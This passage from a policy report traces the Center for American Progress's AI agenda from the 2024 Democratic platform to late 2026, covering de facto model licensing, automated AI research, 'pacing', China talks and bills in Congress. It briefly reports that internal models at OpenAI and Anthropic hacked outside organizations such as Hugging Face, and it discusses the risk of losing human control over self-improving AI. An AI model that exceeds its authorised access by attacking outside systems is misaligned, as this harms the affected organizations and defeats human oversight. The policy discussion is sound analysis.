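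CAP's role in the 2024 platform is harder to establish than its role in 2016, when Hillary Clinton chose Tanden, then CAP's president, as one of her six picks for the drafting committee. None of the eight alumni in this report's table of Biden officials was on either 2024 platform committee, but that table covers only some of CAP's alumni, and the convention book does not give members' employers. The book does list Carmel Martin and Navin Nayak, presumably the CAP alum and the president of the CAP Action Fund, as members of the rules committee, which dealt with the convention's agenda and procedures.

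The drafters had more visible links to the administration. Besides Terrell, they included Marty Walsh, Biden's first labor secretary, and Bharat Ramamurti, a former deputy director of the National Economic Council.

### Where the AI language came from

The platform has a short section on AI, in a chapter about Biden's "Unity Agenda" of issues with support in both parties. Much of the AI section repeats the administration's wording.

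| In the platform | Earlier administration source |
|---|---|
| AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" | The opening sentence of the AI order, word for word |
| The section's title, "Seizing the Promise and Managing the Risks of AI" | Nearly the same phrase in the White House's announcement of the order |
| More protection in health care, financial services, education, housing and transportation | The same five fields, in the same order, in section 2(e) of the AI order, which also lists law |
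| Guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities | Section 4.1(a) of the AI order, which assigned similar work to NIST |
| A ban on voice impersonations | Biden's State of the Union address in March 2024 |

This distinctive wording shows that the drafters worked from the administration's documents. It would be good evidence of CAP's influence if it had come from CAP. CAP could still have influenced the platform indirectly through the AI order, but only as much as it influenced the order itself.

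The passage closest to CAP's work is a commitment that workers should "get a voice in how AI is used in their workplace" and share fairly in the gains. Earlier in 2024, CAP published Aurelia Glass's paper *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*. But the AI order had also called for workers to have a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining, and labor unions had their own reasons to ask for this. The similarity is too general to show that the drafters took the idea from CAP.

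The foreign policy chapter of the Democratic National Committee text also discusses AI. It cites limits on chip exports to China and an agreement between the American and British AI safety institutes as accomplishments, and it raises the possibility of working with China on AI guardrails. These passages, too, mostly describe what the administration had already done.

The platform's AI section leaves out most of what CAP had asked for. It lists the AI Bill of Rights blueprint among the administration's achievements but does not promise to make it binding, CAP's central request in 2023. It also has no AI conditions on grants, no rules for contractors' use of AI and no plan for AI emergencies. The platform's chapter on the economy does attach a condition to federal grants, promising to require employers that receive them not to interfere with workers' efforts to form a union.

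### Weak means and a promise of repeal

The Center for AI Policy, a separate group that lobbied for stronger AI safety laws, agreed with the platform's aims but thought its means were weak. The platform's section on AI supports that view. Democrats wanted extensive testing of powerful models "to ensure safety before public release," and promised to invest in the AI Safety Institute, which worked on such tests within NIST. They did not promise to make the tests mandatory or to let the institute block a model that failed. The Center for American Progress had gone further in 2023, when it proposed government approval of the riskiest AI applications before deployment.

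In the platform they adopted on July 15, Republicans promised to repeal the AI order, which they considered harmful to innovation. That put most of the Democrats' AI agenda at risk, because it largely continued work the order had started. CAP's June proposals were nearly as vulnerable because, although they required no new laws, a president who disagreed with them could decline to use the existing ones.

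## CAP's AI agenda since Tanden's return in 2025

Neera Tanden returned to CAP in early 2025 as president and chief executive, and took charge of the Action Fund. John Podesta, chair of CAP's board, said the country needed a strong critique of Trump's policies and "the development of an alternative agenda," The American Bazaar reported. He cited CAP's past work on health insurance, the Iraq War and climate investments, but not AI. By the fall of 2026, CAP was publishing several AI papers a month, on subjects ranging from store prices to weapons.

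### Who writes about AI at CAP

Some of CAP's writers on AI came from the Biden administration. Zoë Baird, a senior fellow, had been senior counselor for technology to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to the biography published with her article *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). The Commerce Department did much of the work that the AI order required, so Baird had been closer to AI policy than most of the CAP alumni who joined Biden in 2021. Jared Bernstein, who chaired Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, co-wrote CAP papers on AI and pricing, and another that warned the government not to count on AI to fix the national debt.

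Adam Conner, who wrote CAP's 2023 proposals, still runs its technology policy work and wrote or co-wrote its main 2026 papers on advanced AI. Bruce Reed, who led the work on the AI order, is now head of AI at Common Sense Media, according to Tech Policy Press. That group reviews media for families and campaigns for children's safety online.

### Trump's "voluntary" framework

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to hack computer systems. On June 2 Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier," models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which took them off the market for weeks. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's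 request. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner argued in CAP's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 6, 2026) that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. Trump was deciding when companies could release their models, without explicit authority from Congress and under a framework that the White House refused to publish.

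Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worried about abuse. In one hypothetical case, the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to the newest models before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. In another, it holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

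The GPT-5.6 launch is good evidence for Conner's description, because OpenAI waited for an approval that the order did not require. Conner also thought it "certain" that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. That seems likely, but he cited nothing from OpenAI to show that this was why it waited.

Conner wanted Congress to hold hearings and write its own rules for frontier models. Conner thought the president might need temporary power to restrict a model. The administration would have to disclose its actions, companies could challenge them in court, and Congress might be able to override them. These checks would also cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

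This is in slight tension with CAP's 2024 report, in which CAP searched old statutes for powers over dangerous AI. CAP also asked for written plans, a legal opinion and disclosure to Congress in that report, so it has not reversed itself. But it now emphasizes limiting the president much more.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, has the same fear and therefore opposes government pre-approval of AI. It argued in July that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would likely punish politically disfavored companies, and that the danger is especially high for a product that can create speech. CAP would instead allow restrictions and rely on courts and Congress to police them. Those checks would have to work quickly to be of much use, because the controls on Anthropic's models lasted only weeks and a lawsuit could easily take longer.

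### Automated AI research and "pacing"

CAP's other main concern in 2026 was automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies innovation policy, divides this work into two parts: writing the code for experiments and training, and deciding which experiments are worth trying. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. If it also learns to choose experiments well, each generation of models could develop the next with little human help, and progress might become much faster.

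Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the possible result to a Senate subcommittee (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said people at AI companies are now like managers with AI employees, but would become like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs. They would rely on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of this level of automation by the end of 2028.

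"Pacing" means deliberately controlling the speed of this process. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The letter did not specify the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

The Institute for Progress proposed a more concrete version. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift computing power and staff toward safety research or new uses for existing AI. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today, whereas a pause would temporarily stop the development of more powerful models.

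### Talks with China

On September 10, ahead of planned talks between the two governments, CAP published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz. They wanted American officials to open with a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The officials would then ask whether China was open to pacing. If it was, the authors suggested five results to aim for:

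- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, narrow at first
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement from Trump and Xi Jinping committing them to further dialogue

The paper argued that the talks needed self-interest on both sides but little trust. It said that an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Chinese leaders probably saw a reckless American company as the most likely source. It cited a speech in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and a Chinese state television post that distinguished real security threats from commercial competition. This is fairly slim evidence of what Beijing would accept, and the paper itself warned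 against reading too much into the post.

Two days before the paper came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause." CAP replied that Chinese cooperation might change that calculation, so the administration should find out whether China was willing. Other critics expected China to negotiate in bad faith and doubted that anyone could monitor a deal. CAP answered that serious talks had little downside. That is a good defense of holding talks, but it does not explain how either side would catch the other cheating. The Institute for Progress devoted several of its 23 recommendations to that problem, including one for a data center designed for verification.

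CAP staff argued for publishing safety research on the grounds that better methods of controlling AI give no country or company a long-term advantage, and that the United States might benefit from sharing them even if China did not. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product, so companies may be less willing to share it than CAP hopes.

Xi visited Washington later that month. On October 1 CAP published a scorecard by Michael Clark and Fritz, who judged that the administration had failed to secure meaningful wins on AI and other subjects. By CAP's own account, then, the visit did little for its AI proposals.

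### Has CAP changed its mind about a pause?

Conner rejected a six-month pause in AI training in his April 2023 report, and CAP still does not call for a pause. CAP concludes in its September paper that "neither government has to agree that frontier AI should be paused," but that both should have "real options" if human control begins to fail.

CAP now wants governments to develop ways of slowing AI down. The paper gives several reasons: the letter from AI company employees, the growing use of AI to build its successors, and the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July that their internal models had hacked outside organizations. Both companies stopped training their new models after those incidents, then mostly resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

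The companies' support for pacing weakens Conner's old objection that they were unlikely to agree to a pause. His other objection, that a pause would achieve little without a plan, still applies, and CAP responded to it in 2026 by asking the two governments to start making a plan. CAP had already expressed worry about losing control of AI in its 2023 report.

CAP has changed more in which branch of government it wants to lead on AI. In comments to the White House, the Center for American Progress (2023) asked the president to order every agency to identify its existing powers over AI and publish, within 90 days, a plan for using them. Conner thought then that the White House could move faster than Congress. In 2026 he wanted Congress to lead, arguing that no president should have sole control over the release of AI models. That principle is sensible, and it also suited CAP, whose allies had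 lost the White House.

### A committee, a commission or a ban

In November, CAP's article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposed that Congress start by forming a temporary committee of House and Senate members to address the danger of automated AI research. CAP considers the threat "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively."

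Congress has a mixed record with such committees. In 2011 it created one to reduce the deficit and gave its proposals a fast track to a vote, but the members could not agree on any.

Baird had suggested a different body in October, a bipartisan commission that would include company representatives and independent experts as well as congressional leaders. It would issue a first report within six months, on these questions:

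- what the federal government should do about AI, and what capabilities it needs
- what AI developers and users are responsible for, and how to enforce it
- how companies, agencies and allied governments should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

She did not want everything to wait for the report, and called for independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews right away.

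Baird's main precedents were the commissions that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. She also cited a task force convened by the Markle Foundation, which she used to run. Within six months, the task force published a plan for sharing intelligence, and she wrote that the 9/11 Commission later incorporated its recommendations. This shows that outsiders can prepare ideas for Congress quickly, although Baird is not a neutral judge of her own task force.

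In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) proposes that Congress rebuild the technical staff it lost in 1995. Permanent experts could serve any committee, including the one CAP wants, but hiring them would take time, and CAP thinks time is short.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to go much further. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving AI, under criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. CAP takes the milder position that governments should prepare to slow automated research but not prohibit it in advance. If Kokotajlo's estimate is about right, however, the deadline for that preparation could arrive before a committee finishes drafting its report.

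In November, Daniel Castro warned in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* against an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans that might support development pauses, bans on new data centers and expansive regulation. He thought this agenda could hold back American companies and limit AI's economic benefits, and he wanted Congress to speed up adoption in fields such as health care. CAP's September paper partly answers this concern, arguing that safety research needs time to catch up and that competition keeps reducing that time.

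CAP also opposes the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies seek waivers from federal regulations. In a September CAP paper, Nicole Alvarez and Conner called it a "Trojan horse" for broad deregulation.

### Prices, jobs and weapons

In surveillance pricing, a business uses personal data to estimate how much a customer is willing to pay, and sets that customer's price accordingly. The Federal Trade Commission's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), released on August 19, treats the practice as contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations in markets where it is not already normal. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), Megan Shahi, Baird and Bernstein urged the commission to go beyond disclosure by limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving consumers meaningful control over how companies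 use that data to set prices. CAP made the same case in formal comments on September 30.

Other critics had already called the proposal weak. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project described it as "two years too late and not nearly enough," according to IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*. Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey had passed bans on personalized pricing by then. On the other side, Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) criticized the proposal as one-size-fits-all guidance. Its author had also welcomed the failure of an earlier, broader FTC effort to regulate commercial uses of data, arguing that the agency had neglected the benefits to consumers. CAP opposes relying on disclosure, arguing that AI makes personalized pricing more intrusive and opaque, so a notice alone would leave shoppers with little control.

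Aurelia Glass followed her 2024 paper on unions and AI with an October report on sectoral bargaining. CAP's *4 Things To Know About Sectoral Bargaining* explains that this kind of bargaining sets minimum standards for all workers in an industry or occupation. Most American unions negotiate at individual worksites. A union might win limits on automation at one company, but a nonunion competitor could then automate and undercut that company. An industry-wide standard would bind both. Glass argued that collective bargaining helps workers keep their jobs or find new ones during technological change, but that high union membership is sometimes not enough. Expanding sectoral bargaining would require changing the law, so it is a long-term project.

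The next day, Allison McManus called on Congress to put guardrails on military AI in the annual defense bill, so that the Pentagon would protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already finished its version of the bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and that version required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase came from an existing Pentagon directive, so the bill would write into law a policy that the department could otherwise change on its own.

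### CAP and the current AI bills

With Democrats out of the White House, CAP has to work mainly through Congress, where it has often joined debates already under way. Senator Slotkin's office published *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of a bill on military AI, in March. Just Security reported that five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June, months before McManus's paper. In early August, seven weeks before CAP's report on surveillance pricing, Lee Hepner (2026) told senators that about 78 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents supported new laws against the practice. CAP may have helped these causes, but these papers came too late to have started them.

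The origins of one bill on automated research are clearer. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a federal AI center to track the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. The idea came from the letter by AI company employees. Representative Whitesides's office states that the bill "responds directly" to that letter, which CAP also cited in its September paper.

In his August paper, Conner calls two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, "early attempts" to address some of the problems he described, which is approving but short of an endorsement. By early December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the Frontier Act and Senator Adam Schiff had proposed a bill to require approval before the release of advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Both bills would let the government block dangerous models, which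 is close to the power that Conner thought Congress might need to grant. Many other people want the government to have such a power, so a later draft that let Congress override the president's restrictions on a model would be a more distinctive match with CAP's proposals.

House Democrats have also set up a commission on AI to keep their members in touch with "academia, industry and other stakeholders," according to Representative Lofgren's office. CAP and its competitors can both make their case to the commission. Third Way, a more centrist think tank, sent its technology director, Ruth Whittaker, to testify before the Joint Economic Committee in November 2025. *Testimony of Ruth Whittaker* (Whittaker 2025) discusses policies to support innovation. Third Way has since published an AI plan that combines safety guardrails with help for displaced workers.
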